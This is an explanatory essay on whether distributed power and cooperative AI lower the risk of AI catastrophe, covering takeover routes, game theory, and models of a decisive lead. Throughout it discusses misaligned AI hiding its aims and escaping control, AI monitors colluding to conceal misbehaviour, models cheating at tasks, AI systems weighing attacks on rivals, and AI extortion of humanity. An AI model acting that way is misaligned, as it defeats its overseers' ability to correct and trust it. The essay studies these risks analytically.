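# Whether cooperative AI and distributed institutions make an AI catastrophe less likely

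## What the claim says and what it would take for it to be true

An AI catastrophe, or "doom" in the field's shorthand, is human extinction or humanity's permanent loss of control over its future, caused by artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers who take that possibility seriously disagree about who should control the technology. Some think a concentrated world would be safest, in which one AI system, company or state has decisive power over advanced AI and can stop everyone else from acting recklessly. Others think a catastrophe is less likely if many institutions share that power and if developers build AI systems that cooperate with people and one another.

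The Foresight Institute, which makes grants for decentralised AI projects, defends both ideas. In *Welcome New Players*, the institute argues that civilisation is already a superintelligence, because it combines the intelligence of people and institutions to solve problems far beyond any single person. The institute also argues that civilisation serves human interests, since it increasingly favours voluntary cooperation. It would therefore extend civilisation's cooperative arrangements to AI systems as they arrive, rather than replace civilisation with one dominant AI.

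That view combines two claims that need separate support. The first is that spreading power over AI lowers the risk of catastrophe. The second is that investing in cooperative AI lowers it. Cooperative AI is research on making AI systems able and willing to reach mutually beneficial outcomes with people and other AI systems. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks debates on AI risk into chains of reasoning, records two arguments for distribution that don't rely on the systems cooperating. One is that many narrow AI systems are safer than one superintelligence, and the other is that open source and competition keep AI capabilities roughly level.

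Distribution and cooperation can also occur separately. A company that served the whole world from one family of models could train them to bargain fairly and keep promises, but control of AI would remain just as concentrated. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) illustrates distribution without cooperation through an imagined Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing AI reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure seats for their users, and the restaurants' own AI systems overbook in response. Every system does its job, yet hundreds of people go without dinner while tables stand empty in fully booked restaurants. Trivedi and colleagues blame the practice of training and testing each AI system against data that do not react, whereas restaurants, regulators and rival algorithms do. The story is fiction, but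 they can point to research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating.

The two aims can conflict. Having many AI systems is appealing partly because one might expose or block another, but this stops working if the systems cooperate with each other against the people they serve. Researchers call this collusion. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), in which Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues proposed the field, lists collusion among the field's possible harms.

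### Five routes to catastrophe

A disaster is a catastrophe in this sense only if its damage is permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish between extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment. A financial crash or regional war that AI set off would not qualify if people could still recover from it. Sienicki and Sienicki also ask for a separate argument for each step from the initial failure to the permanent result, because evidence that AI can cause severe harm does not show that it can end humanity.

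In an AI takeover, one or more misaligned AI systems (systems pursuing aims that their developers and users did not intend) seize control from people. In misuse, the AI works as designed, but the person using it wants to build a biological weapon or bring down a power grid. Conflict between states, or between AI systems, could destroy humanity without anyone intending it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, worry that people might become a "civilian casualty" of a long war among superintelligent systems. A small group of people could also use AI to seize power over everyone else. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence step by step, without any seizure of power, as AI replaces them in the economy, government and culture. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), this could happen even if every individual AI system did what its users intended.

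Writers disagree on whether a seizure of power by a few people counts as doom. Sienicki and Sienicki define doom as humanity permanently losing meaningful influence over civilisation's course, along with any realistic way to regain it. It is unclear whether an AI-backed dictatorship would meet that definition, because some humans would still be in control and past dictatorships have ended. Other work treats concentrated power as a grave harm in itself. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, the estimated probability of catastrophic harm from centralisation of power stayed above 10% even assuming pragmatic safeguards. The estimates for environmental harm and for inequality and unemployment were also above 10%, so "catastrophic" there probably includes outcomes much less severe than extinction.

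Whether "doom" includes human dictatorship matters to the argument, because distribution bears more directly on dictatorship than on any other route. If nobody can overrule the rest, then by definition nobody has seized power. A definition that excludes dictatorship removes the easiest support for the distribution claim, which must then rest on what distribution does to the other four routes.

Distributing power may reduce some risks and increase others. *Against racing to AGI* stresses that several independent risks make a catastrophe more probable than any one of them does, and that solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, would remove only one. The same arithmetic applies to distributing power. Suppose, with invented figures, that a concentrated world has a 10% risk of takeover and a 2% risk of catastrophic misuse, and that distributing power halves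 the takeover risk to 5% but raises the misuse risk to 8%. If the risks are independent, the chance of escaping both is 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.882 in the concentrated world and 0.95 × 0.92 = 0.874 in the distributed one. The total risk rises slightly, from 11.8% to 12.6%, even though the takeover risk has halved.

So a good argument about one route to catastrophe cannot establish the claim. Distribution has to reduce the risk from some routes by more than it raises the risk from others. That depends on whether rival developers restrain themselves, whether many AI systems fail independently or all at once, and whether wide access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. The cooperation claim depends on whether AI agents will cooperate, and with whom.

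### From concentrated to distributed

Concentrated and distributed worlds, which much of the literature calls unipolar and multipolar, are the ends of a scale. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes the concentrated extreme as a world where one global authority controls a single superintelligent system and keeps order through surveillance and enforcement. At the distributed extreme, AI agents, people and organisations cooperate through shared protocols, institutions and norms, with nobody in charge. Most plausible futures lie between the two. For example, a few governments might each run a nationalised AI project, or companies, nonprofits and public-interest groups might collaborate on shared projects.

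Writers count different things on this scale. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who tentatively judge the multipolar outcome safer, count superintelligent AI systems, while others count the companies or states that own them. The two counts can differ because one company may run a very large number of AI agents. If a single owner controlled all the agents, power would not really be distributed, however many agents there were. The claim depends on several parties holding comparable power, with none able to overrule the rest.

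Institutions, too, can be centralised or decentralised. Dafoe and colleagues use the word for any system of beliefs, norms or rules that shapes how people or machines deal with each other. In a centralised institution, an authority sets the rules and can enforce them, as in a legal system. A decentralised institution has no such authority, so its members enforce its norms themselves, for instance by shunning someone who breaks a promise. Many arrangements mix the two. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Infrastructure*, part of a course on the subject, gives the example of a government that issues identities to AI agents, which then refuse to deal with any agent that lacks one.

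"Distributed institutions" are separate bodies, such as courts, regulators, firms, auditors and states, that can each check the others. A court can be part of a distributed system even though it is centralised internally. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) recommends overlapping authorities for "resilience through redundancy", meaning that if one fails, another may still catch the problem. But it also calls for global coordination to prevent extreme concentrations of power, so even the distributed system it proposes needs some global agreement. Redundancy can also fail when many bodies share a responsibility and none acts on it, which *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* calls an "accountability sink".

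### Two games

Much of the argument about rivals comes from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. In the AI version, two developers, A and B, can each race, developing AI at full speed, or pace, holding development to the speed of safety work. The table lists A's payoff first, and higher numbers are better.

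| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B paces, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. A does better by racing either way, and so does B, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by pacing. This makes the game a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly although all would be better off if they all cooperated. Mutual racing is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no party gains by departing alone. Dafoe and colleagues use different numbers in the same order, and that order creates the dilemma.

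Talking does not help here, because both developers already understand the situation perfectly and a promise to pace gives the other side no reason to do the same. They need something that changes their incentives, such as a binding commitment to pace if and only if the other does, or repeated play in which a developer that defects now loses the other's cooperation later.

If two of the payoffs are swapped, so that pacing together yields 5 each and racing against a developer who paces yields only 3, the game becomes a stag hunt. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. A now does best by doing whatever B does, so there are two equilibria, a good one in which both pace and a bad one in which both race. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If A thinks B will pace with probability *p*,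 pacing is worth 5*p* to A and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so A should pace once *p* exceeds one third. This threshold depends on the payoffs. In Dafoe and colleagues' version, a successful stag hunt is worth 1, a hare is worth 0 and a hunter left alone with the stag loses 1.2, so each hunter must be about 55% sure of the other before joining in.

Whether a credible announcement is enough to secure cooperation depends on which game developers are in. It may be enough in a stag hunt, because a party that expects the other to cooperate wants to cooperate too. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same announcement has no effect unless something enforces it. Developers' payoffs are closer to a stag hunt if they believe a careless race would ruin the winner as well, but they are in a prisoner's dilemma if they expect to win and live comfortably afterwards.

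### Where cooperative AI came from

In a 2020 paper for a workshop at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues argued, among other things, that AI research had put too much effort into games like chess, go and two-player poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss and the players have no reason to cooperate. The overwhelming majority of the 144 distinct games in which two players each have two options contain some common interest. Yet they found that around 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning (training by trial, error and reward) papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers.

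In 2021 Dafoe and five co-authors made the case to a general scientific readership in a *Nature* commentary. The University of Waterloo, where co-author Kate Larson works, summarised it as a call for more research on cooperative games, norms and social tools. Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter divides the proposed work into cooperation between AI systems, between AI systems and people, and between people with AI's help, as when machine translation lets two strangers negotiate. A new nonprofit, the Cooperative AI Foundation, began to support the research.

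The 2020 paper organises the field around four concerns, all of which can be illustrated with self-driving cars. Understanding is the ability to predict what others will do and what they want, such as whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed the car. Communication means getting a message across and having it believed. For example, a car idling in a narrow car park may need to tell the others that it is waiting for a space. Commitment means making promises or threats that others can rely on. A driver may open a gap for a car that wants to cross several lanes, but only if that car can commit to moving on instead of staying in the gap. Institutions are the rules that shape these interactions, such as congestion charges. Communication can help players cooperate in a stag hunt, where each does best by cooperating if the others do. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, each player does better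 by defecting whatever the other does, so cooperation also requires commitment or institutions.

Cooperative AI differs from alignment. Dafoe and colleagues call alignment a "vertical" problem, between a person and the machine that should serve that person, and cooperation a "horizontal" one, between parties who each have their own interests. Research on cooperative AI takes those interests as given. Success in it would therefore not make a misaligned system share human aims, and an AI system that is excellent at finding deals might find them for a criminal gang. Trivedi and colleagues use the word "cooperation" for the process by which a whole society settles on good equilibria and avoids bad ones, and deny that it is a skill developers can add to a system. On that view, nobody could certify an AI system as cooperative by testing it alone.

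### AI capability in late 2026

At the end of 2026, the world is some way from either end of the scale. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In China, dozens of firms can build competitive models. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei all maintain their own, as does the food-delivery company Meituan, which trained its LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips.

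Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and modify their parameters. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far open-weight models trailed the leading model on 3 December 2026, using an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had 337, a level an Anthropic model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

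Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's findings, put the average lag at four months in May 2026. In October, it put the lag for cyber capabilities at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai as the leading open-weight model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. These figures cover different models, dates and tests, so a range of three to eight months is a fairer summary than any single figure. They all compare public models, and as Raschka points out, the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

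## The case that distributed power makes catastrophe less likely

The case for distributing power starts from the fact that nobody knows how to guarantee that an advanced AI system will pursue the aims its developers intended. If one system is going to dominate the world, its developers have to get that system right, perhaps on the first attempt. People might survive some failures if several systems or institutions hold comparable power.

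Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new superintelligent system has a 10% chance of sharing human values. In a concentrated world, where one system defeats all the others, the winner has a 10% chance of being aligned. In a distributed world with a large population of systems, about a tenth will be aligned, so humanity is almost sure to have some powerful advocates. These advocates need not be a majority, since small states often gain influence in international politics by joining coalitions, and people and their AI allies might do the same.

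Having advocates does not guarantee safety, because the other nine-tenths of the systems could form a coalition too. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that persistent war among the systems could reverse their conclusion. Their calculation also treats each system's alignment as independent of the others', but systems that share training methods might all turn out misaligned together.

### How rivals could check each other

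The Foresight Institute takes the US Constitution as a precedent for a world in which nobody can overrule the rest. The Constitution gave each official only the power the job required and set institutions against one another. The framers accepted a slower government because they cared more about avoiding tyranny than about finding ideal rulers. The institute's book *Gaming the Future* recommends the same attitude to AI. It argues that developers should not count on giving a machine the right goals, because philosophers have never settled what is good for people. As long as AI systems pursue their goals in a voluntary, distributed world, it says, "we need not worry about their goal structure".

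That bold claim depends on the word "voluntary", because an AI system that can break into a bank doesn't have to bargain with it. The institute recognises this, and earlier chapters of the book cover computer security and physical defences in which the parties watch one another.

Rivals also have reasons to look for each other's mistakes. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that a single organisation would put less effort into attacking its own AI than an ecosystem of rivals and users would, so a deceptive system could fool it more easily. The public has repeatedly found faults in newly released models that the developers' testers missed. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, thinks failures inside a laboratory or a security agency are more likely to go unnoticed than failures in a product that millions of people use (*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, 2026).

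Barak expects AI systems to do much of the monitoring. He describes the faults of current models as "bounded misalignment", meaning that a model may cheat at a task or overstep to finish it, but does not secretly pursue an unrelated goal. A second model told to monitor the first therefore shares no hidden goal with it, so adding monitors raises the chance of catching a failure. Extra monitors would be useless if all the models shared a hidden goal. Barak cannot rule out that more capable models will develop such goals, but he expects warning signs if developers keep testing throughout training.

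This kind of monitoring requires several AI systems, but one company could run both the worker and the monitor. Separate ownership adds a motive to disclose problems. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in its own product may keep quiet about it, while a competitor, a regulator or a journalist has good reason to publicize it.

According to *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a concentrated project can also be expected to attract thieves and extortionists, and the people inside it to fight for control, with the most ruthless likely to win. Whoever wins could fix one set of values permanently. A mistake in those values would be hard to correct, even if the people who chose them meant well. This risk also applies to a hope the essay records, that the United States could use its lead to lock in Enlightenment values before China catches up.

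The Foresight Institute adds that a bid for domination is dangerous even before it succeeds. A state that expects a rival to take control of the world soon has reason to attack first, and several states have nuclear weapons. The danger exists even if superintelligence is impossible, as long as governments believe in it. The argument is persuasive because it doesn't depend on whether AI is aligned. But a distributed world can face the same danger. In one of Barak's scenarios, a serious AI incident leads Washington to restrict the best models to laboratories and national security, and China starts its own secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary advantage, and the temptation to strike first becomes too strong to resist.

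### Making cooperation pay better than seizure

Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI and its economics, sees AI risk mainly as a problem of poor institutions. He points out that people who want different things mostly live in peace because law, property and trade make peace worthwhile. In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), he extends this argument to misaligned AI. If people can shut down or modify an AI system whenever they like, it has a reason to hide its aims and try to escape. People respond by tightening their controls, and the system then has to get better at deceiving them. Barnett would give it a legal way to pursue its aims, through rights to own property and make contracts.

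Barnett's example is an AI system of roughly human ability that wants as many paperclips as possible. If it steals, it risks being imprisoned or deactivated, and then it can't make any. If it can own property, it can earn money and buy them. Its goal is still alien, but working within the law now serves that goal better than crime does. Barnett thinks people should give AI systems a carefully chosen set of rights while keeping some controls on them.

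A commenter on Barnett's essay replied that many crimes would still be profitable under a system of property rights. Suppose an AI system could double its wealth by secretly releasing a pandemic, but had a 40% chance of getting caught and losing everything. On average, the crime would leave it with 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times its present wealth. Obeying the law would be more profitable only if the chance of getting caught were above 50%. The commenter also imagined all the AI systems together threatening to take humanity's property. Political scientists often argue that rational enemies should prefer a bargain to a destructive war, but this bargain would be extortion, and its terms would get worse for humans as war became less risky for the AI systems.

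Barnett answered that antisocial strategies usually fail because societies have evolved ways to punish them. The commenter put more weight on psychology, arguing that most people badly want to fit in and rarely consider elaborate fraud. Although the Foresight Institute has faith in voluntary cooperation, its view is closer to the commenter's. It attributes much of civilisation's stability to shame and to people's limited ability to fake their motives, and it doubts that developers can easily build either into an AI system.

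Goldstein gives further reasons for doubt in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, arguing that two standard causes of war are especially likely between people and AI systems with broadly human abilities. One is bad information, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret. The other is the commitment problem, in which neither side can trust the other to keep a bargain. An AI system that grows stronger every year cannot easily convince people that it will respect their property when it will soon be able to take it.

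The Foresight Institute also appeals to comparative advantage, the economic principle that even someone who is better at everything gains by specialising and trading. But this shows only that trading with people is better than ignoring them, not that it is better than taking their land and electricity.

Law and trade can restrain a misaligned AI system only if something can enforce the law against it. Barnett's argument is most convincing for systems of roughly human ability, and he expects the first misaligned agents to be too weak to take over the world. Later, the enforcers would have to include other AI systems with a stake in the same courts and markets. According to the Foresight Institute, this depends on no player growing too large. A small player has an interest in upholding rules that let it trade with everyone else, but if one player grows to nearly the size of the rest of the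 world combined, the shared expectation that dealings will be voluntary can collapse.

### AI services instead of one AI agent

The proposals so far mostly accept that powerful AI agents will exist and try to balance them. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions whether anyone needs a single all-purpose agent. He describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each performing a particular task. A translation service, for example, might draw on superhuman knowledge of history and chemistry but use it only to turn one text into another. Developing new AI is also a set of tasks, so services could speed up AI research without any single system rewriting itself. Together, the services could do everything people wanted from a superintelligent agent.

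Drexler thinks that this arrangement lets AI systems compete and check one another, and that people could easily disrupt collusion between them. It would also mean that by the time anyone builds a dangerous agent, the rest of the world already has AI services of similar ability and could have used them to prepare defences.

However, one company could own all the services, and Drexler says that automated research is compatible with strong centralisation. He also lists ways the services could backfire, such as helping someone build the agents he hopes to avoid. In an update four years later, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he writes that dangerous agents could emerge "with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably". He still recommends organising AI into what he calls open agencies, which he considers more transparent and manageable than single agents.

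### Public labs, competition or legal rights

Supporters of distributed power differ widely on who should hold it. Yoshua Bengio, who won a Turing Award for his work on deep learning, proposed a small, closely regulated group of laboratories in a statement to a US Senate forum (*Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, 2023). He said governments should fund several nonprofit labs across liberal democracies. The labs would share information, so that if one AI system escaped control or fell into the wrong hands, the others could help defend against it. Bengio had set out the idea two months earlier in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, in the *Journal of Democracy*. A post on his website, *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, presents it as a "plan B" in case a rogue AI appears despite precautions.

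Bengio opposed giving everyone the most capable AI. He warned that once a developer releases such a model's weights, nobody can know where the copies are or what people do with them. He therefore wanted a regulator to decide whether to permit the release. Developers would also have to show that a potentially catastrophic system was safe before fully training it, and the regulator would have an off-switch.

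Barak is more worried about reserving AI for a privileged few. He opposes measures that reduce competition among AI providers, and wants restrictions to address specific, measurable risks. Much of his concern is about governments. An official ordered to persecute the opposition can refuse, resign or leak the order, but an AI system that only follows instructions will do none of these things. Yet Barak doesn't want AI systems to become whistleblowers, because that would give them political decisions they usually lack the context to make.

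Barak proposes giving strong AI to the people who oversee the government, including courts, legislators, journalists and ordinary citizens. An AI monitor can read more documents than any human auditor. Because people can erase its memory afterwards, a government could also show it secrets that no outsider would be allowed to see. Barak warns that legislatures and courts are adopting AI more slowly than the executive they are supposed to check.

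Barnett would distribute power most widely, because he would give legal standing to the AI systems themselves. Barak would object, since he thinks AI should serve humanity and not lead it. Bengio's regulator could switch a system off, which would recreate the insecurity that Barnett thinks drives AI systems to deceive.

The proposals carry different risks. Five regulated public labs would limit misuse far better than open competition would, but they could all make the same mistake, and their governments might be reluctant to expose one another. Open competition would bring in more people to watch for problems, but also more people who might do harm. A general argument for distributing power does not show which proposal is safer.

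### The decisive-lead objection

All of this assumes that no actor gets far enough ahead to disable the rest. AI that does AI research could make that assumption false, because the first developer to automate its research can use each improvement to speed up the next. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI project needs nine months to get from human-level ability to a crossover point, after which the AI drives most of its own improvement, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would reach strong superintelligence three months before its nearest rival reached the crossover.

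To work out when a lead becomes decisive, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare four lengths of time. Takeoff, *T*, runs from a system's creation until it is acting on its own and able to plan an attack or a defence. The lag, *L*, is how much later the second system's takeoff begins. The first system needs time *A* to prepare and carry out an attack that would permanently disable an undefended rival, and the rival needs time *D* to put a defence in place. The first system can therefore attack at time *T* + *A*, and the second is safe from time *L* + *T* + *D*. One system ends up dominant if

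*T* + *A* < *L* + *T* + *D*, which simplifies to *A* < *L* + *D*.

Takeoff time cancels out of this simple model, so it makes no difference whether takeoff lasts a week or a decade. Bostrom's conclusion differs because he assumes that the leader wins by being much more capable, whereas the model considers only who is ready first. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that the course of takeoff would matter if relative capability affected the odds.

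The result depends heavily on the lag. If the lag averages 15 days, attacks average 30 days and defences average 3, with modest uncertainty about each, the chance that one system dominates is about 0.3%. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example, where the lag is months long and attacks and defences take days, the chance is 92% or more. The leader's nearest rival may be much closer than the open-weight models, which trail by three to eight months, but even a three-month lag would give the leader time to complete any shorter attack before its rival caught up.

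Faster research matters even though *T* cancels, because a more capable system would also plan faster. In an invented example, an attack takes 200 days, a defence takes 50 and the lag is 90, so the rival is safe after 140 days, before the attack is ready. If better AI makes attack and defence four times as fast, at 50 and 12.5 days, but the lag stays at 90, the rival needs 102.5 days and has only 50. If the lag also shrinks to a quarter, to 22.5 days, the rival needs only 35 days and survives. So fast AI research produces a dominant system if it speeds up attacks more than it shortens the lag.

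Several writers expect the lag between the leading AI project and its rivals to stay small. Robin Hanson, in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, argues that innovation rarely comes in single advances large enough to put one small project ahead of the world. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, points to physical limits on hardware, narrow gaps between competitors, and sublinear returns to intelligence (doubling a system's intelligence less than doubles what it can achieve). These are good reasons to doubt that one project will pull far ahead of the rest, but they are weaker evidence against a decisive lead, because a gap that looks short by the standards of past technologies could still last longer than an attack.

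Drexler's better reply is that defenders can start early. In the invented example where the rival was 52.5 days too slow, starting its defence at least that much sooner would save it. Defenders don't need their own superintelligent agent to begin, since they can use today's AI to find and repair weaknesses in their computer systems, but they do have to use the time they have. The outcome also depends on who has access to the best research AI. A developer that keeps it private preserves its lead, while releasing it helps everyone else keep up, including people with bad intentions.

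An AI system that could defeat its rivals might still decide not to attack, because it will compare the value of winning and losing with the value of leaving them alone. Suppose it values winning at 100, losing at 50 and leaving its rivals alone at 60. Attacking is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 20%. If retaliation would lower the value of losing to −100, the chance has to be above 80%. Having more rivals also helps deter an attack, because an attacker seeking sole control has to defeat all of them.

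Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein find that uncertainty about who is ahead also discourages attacks, since a system that might be behind has more reason to defend itself. Bengio's plan for labs to share information could reduce that uncertainty. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model assumes that AI systems cannot bargain. If they can, knowing each other's strength may help them agree. Drexler's more recent *Framework for a Hypercapable World* argues that uncertainty pushes rivals towards cooperation, while transparency lets them verify what they have agreed.

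The most obvious way to shorten the lag is to have more projects, which fill the gaps between the leader and the rest. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer a distributed outcome but don't recommend this, because more projects would make it harder for humanity to agree never to build power-seeking AI, and harder to find and disable any dangerous system that someone built.

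## The case for investing in cooperative AI

In a world where nobody can overrule the rest, rival developers, states and AI systems have to rely on agreements. They must be able to strike bargains, check that the others are keeping them and penalise anyone who isn't. People often fail at this, and AI could make them better or worse at it. Supporters of cooperative AI think research can make improvement more likely, and that this would lower the risk of catastrophe in several ways.

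War is one route to an AI catastrophe. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, suggest that AI might reduce both causes of war that Goldstein stresses: bad information and promises that nobody can trust. An AI adviser might search thousands of possible settlements for one that two governments prefer to fighting, and AI monitors could make a treaty easier to check. But governments also want AI to beat their rivals. Companies already sell military planning tools built on language models, and in one set of simulated crises, all five models tested showed some tendency to escalate.

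Harmful interactions among AI agents, of the kind seen in the phantom restaurant bookings, are another route to catastrophe. They can happen even when every agent serves its user perfectly. Agents may also act too fast for people to step in, as trading algorithms did in the "flash crash" of 2010.

Cooperation might also make a takeover less likely. A leading AI system could decide to attack because it expects a rival to overtake it soon, and a deal that both systems can trust would give it an alternative. This protects people only if the deal includes them, because two misaligned systems could agree to divide the world between themselves.

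Finally, AI could help people reach agreements of their own. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) imagine two people whose AI assistants are trying to book the same holiday accommodation. The assistants bid against each other, and the one that gives way receives compensation, which it can spend on something its user cares about more. Governments could in principle trade concessions in the same way, each giving way where it has least to lose.

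### Contracts, mediators, reputation and shared code

A contract can make racing less rewarding in a prisoner's dilemma between two AI developers. Without a contract, both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both paced. If they sign a contract that imposes a fine of 3 for racing, a developer who races gets 2 instead of 5 when the other paces, and −2 instead of 1 when the other also races.

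| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | −2, −2 |

Under the contract, if B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 2 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pacing and −2 by racing. A therefore does better by pacing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. If the contract takes effect only when both have signed, both have reason to sign, because it raises each one's payoff from 1 to 3.

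*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai et al., 2026) gives the general rule that the penalty must be larger than the most anyone could gain by defecting. Here that gain is 5 − 3 = 2, so any fine above 2 works if the enforcer catches every violation. If it catches only half of them, a fine of 3 averages 1.5 per violation, which is less than the gain from racing, so the fine would have to exceed 4. No fine is likely to deter a developer that expects racing to give it control of the world, since nobody could collect the money afterwards.

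One partial remedy, proposed in *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), is for an AI agent to deposit a bond before it takes on a high-stakes task. The agent would forfeit the bond if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. A smart contract, a program that holds money and pays it out when certain conditions are met, could handle the deposit. But such a program can't judge whether a complicated job was done well, so it would need an AI judge, which someone might manipulate.

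A mediator works without fines by acting for any party that hands over its decision. Suppose the mediator announces that it will pace for both developers if both delegate to it, but will race for a developer that delegates alone. If B has delegated, A gets 3 by delegating too and at most 1 by staying out, because the mediator would then race for B. If B has not delegated, the mediator races for A, so A does as well as it would by racing on its own. Delegating is never worse than racing and sometimes better. But both developers have to give the mediator real control over their work, and a government may not trust a mediator that its rival's companies built.

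Reputation relies on the prospect of future dealings. If A races once and B responds by racing in every later round, A gains 2 immediately and loses 2 in each round that follows. Cooperating is worthwhile for A if every round has at least a one-half chance of being followed by another. Reputation also works among strangers, who can refuse to deal with A once they hear what it did. It fails if a cheat can return under a new name, which is easy for software, so *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes tying every agent's identity to a verified legal owner. Reputation also offers little protection against a takeover, because an AI system that expects to win permanently doesn't need anyone's trust later.

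Unlike people, AI agents can also show each other their code. Each side could submit a program that cooperates if the other side's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both submit this program, they get 3 each. If one side submits anything else, the other side's program defects and the first side gets at most 1. Neither side therefore gains by switching, even if they meet only once and nobody enforces anything.

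That program is brittle, because two copies that differ by a single comma will defect against each other. A more flexible version looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that two such programs can find their proofs and cooperate, even though the reasoning sounds circular. Today's AI models are much harder to reason about, since nobody can predict their behaviour just by reading their billions of parameters. Each side would also have to be sure that the other was running the code it had disclosed. According to Hammond and colleagues, many of the results on credible commitment and transparency are still theoretical.

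Copies of one model might cooperate without reading each other's code. Each could reason that the other will probably make the same choice, so if it cooperates, the other probably will too. With the original payoffs and no fine, an agent that reasons this way should cooperate if it thinks the chance of a matching choice is above 5/7, or about 71%. Decision theorists disagree about whether this is rational, because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's.

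### How groups of AI agents fail

Hammond and colleagues divide failures among groups of AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but choose incompatible actions. For example, a driving model trained on American conventions pulls to the right for an ambulance, while one trained on Indian conventions pulls to the left. Such a pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes.

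Conflict, broadly defined, is any outcome between agents with different aims that could be improved for one without hurting another. It includes war and lawsuits, but also overfishing, or a bank run that starts when AI assistants all move their users' savings at once.

Collusion includes algorithms fixing prices and an AI monitor concealing misbehavior by the system it is supposed to watch. Agents can collude even if their interests never conflicted, as when two systems share the same misaligned aim.

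The three failures need different remedies. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting one another. But greater ability may make conflict and collusion worse, because both can be profitable. Pierucci and colleagues similarly argue that common technical standards can reduce miscoordination, but that agents will keep fighting or colluding until someone changes their incentives. Developers could look for all three failures before release by testing each model among other agents that adapt to what it does, as Trivedi and colleagues recommend.

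This is good evidence that well-behaved agents can do harm together, but weaker evidence about extinction or permanent loss of control. Hammond and colleagues deliberately chose concrete examples smaller in scale than the catastrophes other writers describe. People can recover from a blocked ambulance route or a fall in share prices. An argument about catastrophe needs a further step, such as AI systems escalating a nuclear crisis or a group of agents acquiring abilities that none of its members has.

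### General AI as a network of agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind develop the second possibility. They think artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do any task that people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of lesser agents that pass work to one another. Most safety research assumes instead that AGI will arrive as a single system.

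A group of AI agents could write a financial report that no single agent could write alone. One agent plans the work, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth writes code to analyse the trends. The first then assembles the report. If enough agents can find and hire one another, the network might be able to do almost anything. It could also gain this ability suddenly, when someone introduces a better way of assigning tasks, and people might not notice because no individual agent had changed.

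The argument for a patchwork is partly economic, since businesses rarely pay for the best model when a cheap specialist will do. It also rests on the limits of single models, but that part of the argument has weakened. In 2025, Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models had a time horizon below three hours on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes half the time. METR, an evaluation group, reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). A single general system now looks less remote, but the cost argument still applies, and powerful models would interact with each other anyway.

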